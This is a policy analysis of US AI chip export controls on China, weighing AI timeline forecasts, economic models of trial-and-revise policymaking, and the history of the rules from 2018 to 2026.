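Knowing the crossover date would not settle whether denial was worthwhile, because computing power may matter far more in some years than in others. The main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build better AI. In "full RSI", models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group says this is not yet possible but may be close. In its view, the central question for chip policy is whether full RSI would give the leader a decisive advantage or have effects that spread gradually.

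Anthropic is the best-known company arguing that the controls could be decisive. It expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks that closing the gaps in the controls now could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with the few months that most measurements show today. It argues that extra compute leads to better methods and models, and that those models then do more of the research, so an early advantage in chips keeps growing.

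In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He wants American companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds talks with China and continued export controls to this plan. The controls matter more under the plan than in an ordinary race, because the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

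The best outside evidence on the speed-up comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses a simple extrapolation from the findings to suggest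 that full RSI could be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the main case for gradual effects in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change the world. Companies have to build products around a new capability, reorganise their work and deal with regulators. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

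The closest thing to a test comes from software companies, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. Yet Narayanan observes that they release software only moderately faster and that the benefit to users is unclear. People still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he expects the same in AI research. But he treats full recursive self-improvement as an exception, because a closed loop could remove the people who keep the process under control. His disagreement with Anthropic is therefore partly about whether such a loop will come soon.

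Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that even a closed loop would run away, and calculates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself. In a simple model, each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large, and the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. The loop sustains itself only when r reaches 1. If it is now five to ten times too weak, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11–25% to the original improvement. METR's later finding doesn't refute this, because a laboratory can work twice as fast and still find that each new advance takes more than twice the work. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the answer.

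Others on the gradual side care less about who has the best model than about who uses AI most widely. Hao Chen, a Harvard researcher, argues in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that success depends on getting AI into factories and services, which takes suppliers, capital and customers as well as good models. Chen thinks the controls have slowed China's leading laboratories but may harm American interests in the long run. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, also played down RSI as another step in the normal development of AI, and argued that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner.

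### How one crossover date supports opposite policies

If the ban began in October 2022, the crossover on the path with 40% growth comes in early 2030. The rival gets 142 fewer units over the first four years than it would have without the ban, but 257 more over the first twelve.

People who agree on how this ban will affect China's chip supply can still disagree about the policy, because they may differ on which years matter most. Someone who expects AI to settle the contest by 2028 should favour the ban even if they are certain that it will leave China with more chips in 2034, while someone with the same forecast for chips who thinks 2034 matters as much as 2026 should oppose it.

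*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes this disagreement between Amodei and the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks the bans encourage competitors in an industry that America dominates. It also cites Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who thinks the restrictions will eventually let China win unless AI produces something important first.

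The middle forecasts are the hardest to turn into a policy. Nathan Lambert, also quoted by ICLE, took the two-year predictions of AI chief executives and added a few years to account for their incentives, arriving at 2030 or a little later. If that is when AI matters most, the result depends on the growth rate, which nobody knows. In the example, China in 2030 would be ahead of its no-ban path at 60% growth, about level at 40%, and far behind at 25%.

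Timelines also affect which products a government should withhold. Thompson would allow sales of finished chips but tighten controls on chipmaking machines. Those controls take longer to work, so this approach suits a long timeline. If the timeline is short, controls on chips and remote access matter more, since a new ban on machines would probably have little effect on Chinese models before about 2030.

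The two sides' forecasts also tend to match their other interests. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that support for strict control was strongest among national security officials and analysts who expected dramatic advances soon. Support for spreading American AI abroad came mainly from businesses and from analysts with longer timelines. A third group, between the two, wanted to use exports as leverage. This pattern is a reason to be cautious about how confidently people hold their forecasts, though it doesn't make any of the forecasts wrong.

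Some critics think that a lead is worth little on any timeline. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that countries shouldn't give up safety rules for an advantage that disappears so quickly. The same objection applies to giving up chip sales for a lead. Someone who expects full recursive self-improvement could answer that even a lead of a few months would suffice if AI were improving fast enough. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint, and would rather governments invest in defences throughout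 society.

### Why observation has not settled the matter

Even with four years of data on broad controls, nobody can observe how China would have developed without them. Economists sometimes estimate this kind of outcome from a weighted mix of other countries, but no mix of South Korea, India and Germany has China's market, industrial policy and rivalry with Washington. People can therefore accept the same figures and draw opposite conclusions. Chen says that Chinese suppliers had less than 10% of China's AI chip market before the 2022 controls and nearly 50% three years later, and credits the "sense of urgency" that the controls created. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that supports the controls, and Anthropic both counter that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls.

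Leakage weakens the test. If smuggled and rented chips replace half of the lost imports in the example, the country loses 20 units a year instead of 40. Analysts then observe the effect of a leaky ban, from which they may learn little about a strict one. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only by exploiting such gaps and copying American models. It cites charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. The small gap between Chinese and American models is consistent with both views.

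Stockpiles delay the effects of export controls. Chinese companies bought enough foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 ban to supply Huawei into 2026. An analyst who compared Huawei's output in the year before the ban with the year after would have concluded that the ban had no effect. By the time the shortage arrives, other rules will have changed too, so it will be hard to tell which rule caused output to fall.

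Companies also act before a rule applies to them. YMTC was already replacing American technology in 2019, so the years before the controls are not a clean baseline. AI Frontiers suggests that the controls may have led state-owned companies to buy chips they didn't need, because the restrictions signalled that AI data centres were politically important, though it calls the evidence for this explanation weak. It cites 2025 media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused. If many chips are unused, counts of installed chips overstate how much computing China's researchers have.

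The rules change often. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a "continuous churn of updates" between 2022 and 2024. The Asia Society then counted 14 months of loosening under the Trump administration, including a revenue-sharing agreement between Nvidia and the US government. BIS tightened the rules again in November 2026. Many months pass between buying a chip and releasing a model trained on it, so several different policies may have affected a single model.

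Finally, the people with the best information often gain from exaggerating or hiding it. Anthropic thinks Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile to influence American policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic has its own interest, because it competes with China's open models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and Huawei doesn't publish its output. Enforcement records may be incomplete too. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS.

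Even simple facts can be in dispute, such as which chips DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Chen says that DeepSeek did not use Nvidia hardware. Anthropic, writing a few weeks after V4 came out, cited American government and media reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips. V4 is evidence that denial pushed a leading Chinese laboratory to stop relying on Nvidia if Chen is right, and evidence of leakage if the reports are.

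### What is known, disputed and unknown

The evidence is strongest on immediate effects and weakest on what Chinese companies and leaders would have done without the controls. The effects on strategic choice are especially hard to measure. Critics cited by the Asia Society complain that broad restrictions lack clearly defined or measurable security gains. The effect on diplomacy is also disputed. Anthropic expects talks on AI safety to go best when America has a large lead, while Xiang Ligang, a Chinese analyst quoted by Stan, objects that Amodei wants China to cooperate while restrictions slow it down.

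| | Well supported | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research capacity | Chinese laboratories have less compute than they want, which limits their experiments and the number of users they can serve. | Whether tighter controls could greatly widen the gap in models. Anthropic thinks so; Chatham House expects controls alone to largely fail. | How good Chinese models would be if their makers could buy any chip. How much computing the Chinese armed forces have lost. |
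| Innovation | Chinese customers switched to domestic chips sooner, and suppliers of substitutes gained business. | Whether the controls bring forward the date when China can match the best foreign chips. CSIS has warned that it could leapfrog them; Anthropic sees little evidence that it will catch up. | How fast Chinese chip output would have grown without the controls, and so whether there is a crossover date at all. |
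| Strategic choice | China has used minerals to win concessions on chip policy and has held back purchases that Washington allowed. | Whether a larger American lead would help or hinder an agreement on AI safety. | Whether denial makes a war over Taiwan more or less likely. |

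## When uncertainty favours trying a policy and revising it

When nobody can be sure whether a new chip restriction will work, the case for trying it depends partly on what the government could learn from it and whether it could undo the effects. Uncertainty alone isn't enough to decide, though supporters cite it as a reason for Washington to try the restriction and opponents cite it as a reason to hold back.

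Policy experimentation means adopting a measure partly to learn its effects, and planning to revise it based on the results. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this is better than the alternatives, though mostly while studying other subjects, such as shop prices and the end of communism.

### Why a losing bet can be worth trying

Suppose a government is considering a chip restriction for a period of, say, three years. It sees a 40% chance that the restriction will work, which would be worth +10 a period, and a 60% chance that it will backfire, which would be worth −8 a period. Selling the chips as before is worth 0. The numbers are invented, and they stand for everything the government cares about, from military advantage to lost sales. For a single period, the restriction is worth

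0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8

so the government should reject it.

Now suppose there are two periods, and that after the first the government will know whether the restriction works. If it works, the government keeps it and gains another 10. If it backfires, the government goes back to selling and gets 0. Trying the restriction is then worth

−0.8 + 0.4 × 10 = 3.2

so the government should try it, even though it will probably fail. A government that had to keep the restriction for both periods would expect to lose 1.6. The difference of 4.8 is the option value, the worth of being able to change a decision once more is known. It comes entirely from the 60% chance of avoiding a second loss of 8.

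Greater uncertainty makes the option more valuable. If the restriction would either gain 16 or lose 12, with the same probabilities, its average is still −0.8, but the trial is worth 5.6. The government can keep the larger gain by continuing the restriction, or avoid further losses by ending it. If the restriction were certain to lose 0.8, there would be nothing to learn and no reason to try it. In the original example, each further period adds 4 to the value of the trial.

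Economists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can learn about each one only by paying to play it. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies the idea to a seller who doesn't know how many customers would pay a higher price. The seller should sometimes charge that price to find out, even if it will probably reduce the day's takings. But even a seller who experiments optimally may settle on the wrong price for good, because a few unlucky days can make the better price look bad, and once the seller stops charging it, they get no more evidence about it.

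### Unclear results and lasting damage

A real trial may not give a clear answer. Suppose it reveals the truth with probability q and otherwise reveals nothing. After an uninformative trial the odds are still 40 to 60, so the government goes back to selling. The trial is worth −0.8 + 4q, which is positive if q is above 0.2, so a one-in-four chance of a clear result would be enough to justify it.

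A misleading trial can do more harm than an uninformative one. Suppose the trial always gives an answer but the answer is right only 80% of the time. The government will then drop a working restriction one time in five and keep a harmful one just as often. The trial is worth

−0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 8 = 1.44

A trial stops being worthwhile if it gives the right answer less than about 64% of the time. If the trial wrongly indicated that the restriction had failed, the government would put the chance that the restriction works at only 14%. Even if a second trial were certain to reveal the truth, it would be worth running only if the government could use the answer for at least four more periods. The government could therefore get stuck with the wrong policy, as Rothschild's seller gets stuck with the wrong price.

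Chip denial has a further problem, which is that a government can withdraw its rule but not the rival's reaction to it. If the restriction backfires because the rival builds a new industry, the industry will still be there when sales resume. Call this lasting loss K. It arises only if the restriction backfires, so the trial is now worth

−0.8 + 4q − 0.6K

With full learning, K has to be below about 5.3. If K is 3, which is less than half the loss from one bad period, q has to exceed 0.65.

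| Chance of a clear result (q) | Value with no lasting loss | Value if K = 3 | Value if K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 65% | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 50% | 1.2 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.8 | −3.6 |

A moderate lasting loss therefore more than triples the chance of a clear result needed to justify the trial. Having more periods in which to use the result may not justify it either, if the new industry does damage in every later period. Each extra period then adds 4q and subtracts 0.6 times the damage. If the damage is 7 a period, even a perfectly clear trial (q = 1) gains 4 and loses 4.2 in each extra period, so it makes a net loss however long the government can use the result.

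The option to turn back was also central to the debate over how to end communism. After 1989, Eastern European governments had to decide whether to introduce market reforms all at once or in stages. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled this choice for a government that doesn't know how the reforms will turn out. They found that a gradual package can be easier to start, because people who would vote against the whole programme may accept a first step that they can reverse early. Similarly, the government in the example should reject two fixed periods of restriction but accept one period with the option to stop.

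Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, contrasts two schools of thought about these reforms. The first, which Roland calls the Washington Consensus view, expected sure gains. Its supporters wanted governments to push reforms through quickly and make them hard to undo. They also feared that groups profiting from partial reforms would block the rest. The second, which Roland prefers, stressed that a whole economy might end up much better or much worse off. Its supporters wanted governments to keep reforms flexible and begin with those most likely to show good results, because early success would win support for the harder steps.

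Both schools have a point about chips. Chinese chipmakers that grew under an American ban have good reason to ask Beijing to keep foreign chips out after Washington lifts the ban. Beijing held back many of the H200s that Washington allowed in 2026, so a reversal by one government may not restore the old trade. An easily reversed policy may also have less effect, because allies are reluctant to join it. But Dewatripont and Roland found that gradual reform may increase investment, because investors have less to gain by waiting.

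### Searching among many possible rules

The example has only two policies, but a government can set a performance limit for chips almost anywhere. Callander (2011), in *Searching for Good Policies*, studied how voters find a good policy by trial and error when they can choose from a whole range.

In the model, each policy is a point on a line. Voters know the result of the present policy and the direction in which results tend to improve. But the actual results wander up and down unpredictably along the line, so a change can make things worse. The further a new policy is from anything tried before, the less certain its result. Voters dislike both a bad expected result and uncertainty, and for a typical voter

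value of a policy = −(expected distance from the ideal result)² − variance

where the variance measures how uncertain the result is. Suppose the present result is 10 units from the ideal, and each step along the line brings it 1 unit closer on average but adds 4 to the variance. A change of x steps is worth −(10 − x)² − 4x, which is highest at x = 8. The voters make a large change but stop 2 units short of where they expect the ideal to be, because the last steps add more risk than benefit. If the present result were already within 2 units of the ideal, they wouldn't experiment at all.

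Callander found that voters' search for a good policy usually begins with bold changes in one direction. Once they have tried policies on both sides of the ideal, they look for a compromise in between, and the changes get smaller. The search often ends well, but it can also stop at a bad policy because every untried alternative looks too risky. The voters in the model care only about the next result, not about what a trial would teach them for later, so a more patient government would presumably experiment more.

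The model gives some support to large experiments at the start. One of Callander's examples is the US Federal Reserve's attempt to control money supply growth between 1979 and 1982. The results were mixed and the Fed abandoned the policy, but the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that it had been a valuable lesson because it was so radical.

### Waiting for information

A government can sometimes learn about a restriction by waiting instead of trying it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a decision to develop natural land that nobody could later restore. If information about the consequences will eventually arrive whether or not the land is developed, a government that develops it now gives up the chance to use that information. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by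 delaying an irreversible commitment. It gives a reason to wait only if there is uncertainty, the act is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn.

Suppose the restriction in the example has a 60% chance of working instead of 40%. Its expected value is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 a period. If the government can never lift it, imposing it now is worth 5.6 over two periods. If the government waits one period and learns in the meantime whether the restriction works, it will impose it only if it does, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is slightly better, even though the restriction has a positive expected value in both periods. A government that can lift the restriction should try it straight away, because the trial is worth 2.8 + 6 = 8.8.

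An irreversible policy can still be worth imposing at once. At a 70% chance of success, imposing the permanent restriction immediately is worth 9.2, compared with 7 for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, make the same point in defence of the original theory, which they say only adjusts the comparison between acting and waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates the theory to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment. A company that can postpone building a factory shouldn't build it as soon as it expects to break even, because it can't get its money back if the market then turns out badly.

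The main question is whether we will learn about a policy's effects without trying it. Fisher and Hanemann call learning that doesn't require the act "independent learning" and learning that does "dependent learning". An oil company may have to drill a well to find out how much oil lies under the seabed, but biologists can study the medical uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions are like the forest example.

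Return to the restriction with a 40% chance of success. If waiting would reveal the truth as surely as trying, then waiting is worth 4 and trying is worth 3.2. If waiting reveals the truth with probability w, trying is better only if

q − w > 0.2 + 0.15K

With K = 3, the trial is worth it only if its chance of revealing the truth is at least 65 percentage points higher than the chance from waiting. If waiting has a 40% chance of settling the question, the trial can't be worth it, because it would need a 105% chance.

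Washington will learn some things relevant to chip denial whether or not it adopts another restriction, such as whether AI can speed up AI research and how well Huawei's stacked transistors work. But it can't observe how Chinese companies respond to losing a product while they can still buy it, and past restrictions on other products offer only hints.

Arrow and Fisher's argument can also favour restricting first, because selling may be just as hard to undo. Suppose one period of sales causes a lasting loss M if the restriction would have worked. If K were 3 and waiting were as informative as trying, trying would still be better if M exceeded 6.5. M is probably fairly small for finished chips, since new purchases soon far exceed the old stock. It could be large for lithography machines, which keep making chips for many years and which a rival's engineers can study. People who want to "wait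 and see" about machines therefore need to say whether they would keep selling them in the meantime, because that is also a commitment.

### Doing less than seems best

Instead of waiting, a government might act cautiously. In 1967 the American economist William Brainard studied a policymaker who knows what result to aim for but not how strongly the policy will affect it. Suppose the target is 10, and each unit of policy moves the result by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the policymaker wants to keep the average squared miss as small as possible, the best amount of policy is

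10 × 1 ÷ (1² + 0.5²) = 8

A policymaker who was certain of the effect would choose 10. The uncertainty grows with the size of the policy, so cutting the last two units reduces the risk by more than it worsens the expected result. If the standard deviation were 1, the best amount would be 5.

In the central banker Alan Blinder's summary, policymakers should work out the best response as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a paper from Australia's central bank, notes that Blinder considered the principle "extremely wise" but admitted that it doesn't always hold. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the principle to many periods and finds that the policymaker should then move towards the target gradually.

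This advice suits interest rates better than chip restrictions. A central bank can usually expect a rise in interest rates half as large to have about half the effect. But a chip restriction half as strict might do much less than half the good and most of the harm, because a rival may respond to the threat of being cut off almost as strongly as to the cut-off itself. Gregory Allen made this complaint about the early American controls.

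Caution also makes it harder to learn. If a restriction half as strong has half the effect, and the data are as noisy as before, researchers need four times as many observations to measure the effect equally well. Washington can't get them by repeating the restriction across several countries, because it has only one target. Fisher and Hanemann likewise point out that the best size of a trial depends on how much a government has to do before it learns anything. One exploratory well may be enough for an oilfield, but banning a single minor component would provide little evidence of what happens when every Chinese laboratory loses its best chips at the same time.

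### Trying both policies at once

A government can also limit its mistakes by using two policies side by side. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives the example of "x-pox", an imaginary disease that kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that only one works, but not which. Giving everyone the same treatment will save either everybody or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population will certainly save half. The results will also show doctors which treatment to give anyone who falls ill later.

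Manski recommends choosing the mixture with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between the result a government gets and the best it could have got. In the chip example, suppose the government restricts a share d of its sales. If the restriction works, the regret is 10 × (1 − d), because the government should have restricted everything. If it backfires, the regret is 8 × d. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

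d = 10 ÷ 18 ≈ 56%

The government's worst possible regret is then about 4.4, compared with 8 for a complete ban and 10 for no ban. The calculation doesn't use the 40% and 60% probabilities, which is an advantage if nobody has a sound basis for them, as is arguably the case with long-run chip denial. A government that trusted them would restrict nothing in a single period. However, the answer depends heavily on the worst outcome anyone considers possible, so people may disagree about that instead. If the restriction might cause a loss of 30 instead of 8, the recommended share falls to 25%.

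Manski would repeat the calculation as evidence comes in. In another of his examples, a school district knows that pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under its present curriculum, but the average under a new programme could be anything from 0 to 4. The district starts by giving the programme to 32.5% of pupils. As the results prove better than the old curriculum's, it raises the share to 40%, 50%, 70% and, in the fifth year, 100%. Each year's choice is the best available by this measure at the time, so the district does not sacrifice pupils in the early years for later ones.

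Washington could try something similar by restricting some products or customers and leaving comparable ones alone. It accidentally did this with its 2007 rule on military uses. But the method works poorly if the two groups affect each other. Manski gives the example of carbon emissions, where a government can regulate only some factories but all of them share one atmosphere. Similarly, if Washington allows chip sales to Alibaba but not to DeepSeek, DeepSeek may be able to rent Alibaba's chips. Both may also use a domestic supplier that improves because of the ban, and comparing the two companies would miss that effect.

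### When the subject of the trial is an opponent

A rival state may gain a great deal by spoiling a US policy experiment, whereas school pupils have no reason to spoil the district's. The rival knows that the United States will probably keep a restriction that seems to work and may drop one that doesn't.

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem. A shop that sells to the same customer twice would like to use the first price to learn how much the customer will pay, but a customer who expects this may turn down a good offer to get a lower price later. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that the seller's best choice is often a price that reveals nothing. The seller may even charge less than the lowest value the customer could place on the product, to stop the customer from sending false signals. Experiments can therefore be worthless when the customer understands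 their purpose, even if they would be useful with an ordinary customer.

A rival hurt by a restriction has a reason to look unharmed. It might use up its stockpiles to release an impressive product, or announce factories that are years from full output. If it can disguise a successful restriction as a failure with probability h, the trial in the example is worth −0.8 + 4 × (1 − h) − 0.6K. The trial is then worthwhile as long as h is below 80% if there is no lasting loss (K = 0), or below 35% if K = 3.

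A rival whose industry benefits from the restriction has the opposite incentive, because complaining of hardship may persuade Washington to keep the restriction. Each time this works, Washington loses another 8. If K were 3 and the rival could deceive Washington only in this way, the trial would be worthwhile only if the deception worked less than about 29% of the time. If the rival looks the same whether the restriction helps or hurts it, Washington learns nothing from the trial.

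Weakness is generally easier to fake than strength. A company can keep a good model private, but it can't publish the weights of a model it doesn't have. A strong Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips would therefore be better evidence that denial had failed than a Chinese executive's complaint would be that denial was working. Washington can also look for evidence that is hard to hide, such as the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof. Concealment also hurts the rival, because a company can't sell products it is hiding.

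The rival can also use the trial to prepare for the next step, for example by stockpiling. If these preparations reduce the later gain from a successful restriction from 10 to 7, then with full learning and K = 3 the trial is worth only 0.2. If they reduce the gain to 6, the trial is not worth running. Brainard's advice to move gradually is much less attractive against an opponent because each small step gives warning of the next.

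The models of repeated experiments also assume that a policy's effects don't change between trials. In Callander's model, a policy has the same result every time voters choose it. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, assumes that each new group of people will respond to a treatment as the previous one did. But Chinese chipmakers in 2027 will have spent years adapting to American restrictions, so a measure that failed in 2022 might work then, or one that worked might fail.

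A willingness to revise a restriction may also invite retaliation. If Beijing believes that Washington will back down under pressure, it can limit rare earth exports to force the removal of a rule that is working. Washington would then end the trial without learning whether the restriction was any good, and its retreat would encourage Beijing to retaliate again.

A short trial avoids some of these dangers, but it can't show what Chinese companies would do under a ban they expected to last. They are less likely to build factories if they expect American chips back in two years, which is also why a ban with a believable end date should leave a smaller lasting loss. Manski describes a similar weakness in medical trials, which may measure patients' cholesterol because researchers can't wait to count heart attacks. A two-year chip ban can show how many sales Nvidia lost and perhaps how long Chinese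 models were delayed. Short bans are the easiest to reverse but provide the least evidence on whether ten years of denial would produce a stronger Chinese industry.

### The condition a trial has to meet

The example can be written more generally. Let p be the chance that a restriction works, G its gain in each later period if it does, N the number of later periods, and c the expected loss during the trial. For a restriction that the government would otherwise reject, a trial is better than waiting if

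p × G × N × (q − w) > c + (1 − p) × K

Uncertainty favours an experiment only if it would reveal more than the government would learn by waiting (q well above w), leave little lasting damage if it fails (a small K), and cost little while it runs (a small c). If q is no higher than w, the left side is zero or less, and no amount of uncertainty can justify the trial.

By this test, limits on renting foreign data centres are better suited to experiments than limits on chipmaking machines. Washington can restore access to rented chips within days, and the effect on Chinese laboratories should be visible within a year or two. A ban on machines takes much longer to show results, and by then Chinese toolmakers may have customers they will never lose. The option of revising a machine ban later is therefore a poor reason to adopt it. Supporters can still argue that the ban will probably work, or that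 machines already sold would do more lasting harm than a failed ban, but they need evidence for those claims.

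## How chip restrictions have been tested and revised since 2018

The United States has changed its restrictions on chips for China more than a dozen times since 2018. Each change reflected a belief about what Chinese companies couldn't do without, and the companies' responses often exposed gaps in the rules that officials then tried to close. This process was only partly trial and error, because several of the biggest changes came before anyone could have measured the effects of the previous rule.

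### ZTE and Huawei, 2018–2020

In April 2018, BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump, who was in the middle of trade talks with Beijing, then let the company pay a $1 billion fine, and BIS lifted the ban in July. US officials and other Chinese technology companies had seen how much damage the United States could do by withholding parts.

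BIS put Huawei, which Washington considered a spying risk, on the Entity List in May 2019, expecting the loss of American suppliers to cripple the company. But TSMC kept making Huawei's best chips in Taiwan, because the chips had too little American content for the listing to apply. Some American suppliers kept selling to Huawei from their foreign factories for the same reason.

In May 2020, BIS extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so BIS covered those too in August. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, although part of the fall came from the sale of its Honor business.

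Huawei then turned to SMIC. BIS had listed SMIC in December 2020, but reserved its strictest treatment for equipment useful only for chips at 10 nm or below. Most machines can also make older chips, so SMIC kept buying equipment. In July 2022 analysts found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine, and a year later Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC.

Officials could learn from the Huawei rules because each revision closed one gap and they could see its effect on one company's supply chain. Huawei also learned from the revisions and stockpiled chips before each deadline.

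### Thresholds and the chips that fitted under them

By 2022, officials had decided that listing companies one at a time was too slow, so the October controls covered all of China. They restricted an AI chip only if it reached both a performance score of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Officials included the second threshold because they believed chips with slow links would be of little use for training large models, which requires thousands of chips working together. Nvidia continued selling to China by slowing the links on its chips, and DeepSeek later trained a strong model on them.

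BIS responded a year later, in October 2023, by dropping the link-speed limit and adding one on performance density, the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could get round the rule by joining many small chips that each scored below 4,800.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on a measure that the new rules limited to 2,400. Its density was 2.9, just below another limit of 3.2. The H20 did arithmetic only about 15% as fast as an H100, but it had better memory, and BIS had not limited memory speed. That omission mattered more once developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering, because generating text depends heavily on memory.

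Both redesigns gave BIS useful evidence about its thresholds, but BIS took about a year to act on it each time. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could buy the redesigned chips, which kept working after the next rule took effect.

### More parts, more countries

In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, more kinds of chipmaking equipment and about 140 more organisations, mostly Chinese. It published the central measures in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Officials believed memory was the part of an AI chip China was least able to make. They were probably right, but Chinese companies had stockpiled enough foreign memory to hide the effect for more than a year.

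A month later, BIS tightened its rules for foundries after TSMC unknowingly made AI chips for Huawei that another company, Sophgo, had ordered. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance by showing that BIS has approved the designer.

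The Biden administration's last major change extended chip licensing to nearly the whole world. Smugglers were buying chips through third countries, and officials feared they would move to another country whenever Washington restricted one. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office, let eighteen allies and partners buy freely, limited how many chips most other countries could buy, and continued to bar sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed AI models.

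Most of the requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from the chip industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. As a result, nobody found out whether worldwide licensing would have reduced smuggling or, as its critics predicted, driven buyers to Chinese suppliers. Morrison Foerster notes that the announcement left companies unsure which parts of the framework still applied. BIS did not formally remove most of the framework until November 2026.

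### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or link speed. The government said H20s might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use.

The ban lasted three months. After the rare-earth dispute and the June trade deal, the administration agreed in July to license the H20 again. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales in China. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Officials now hoped that licensed sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chips.

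Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much faster chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The government planned to collect its share as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. BIS published the conditions in January 2026. They set a performance limit more than four times the level at which BIS began restricting chips in 2022.

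The January rule drew on some earlier experience by limiting memory speed, which the 2023 thresholds had left out. According to the Federal Register text, buyers must also screen their customers so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely, and the exports must not take foundry capacity away from American customers.

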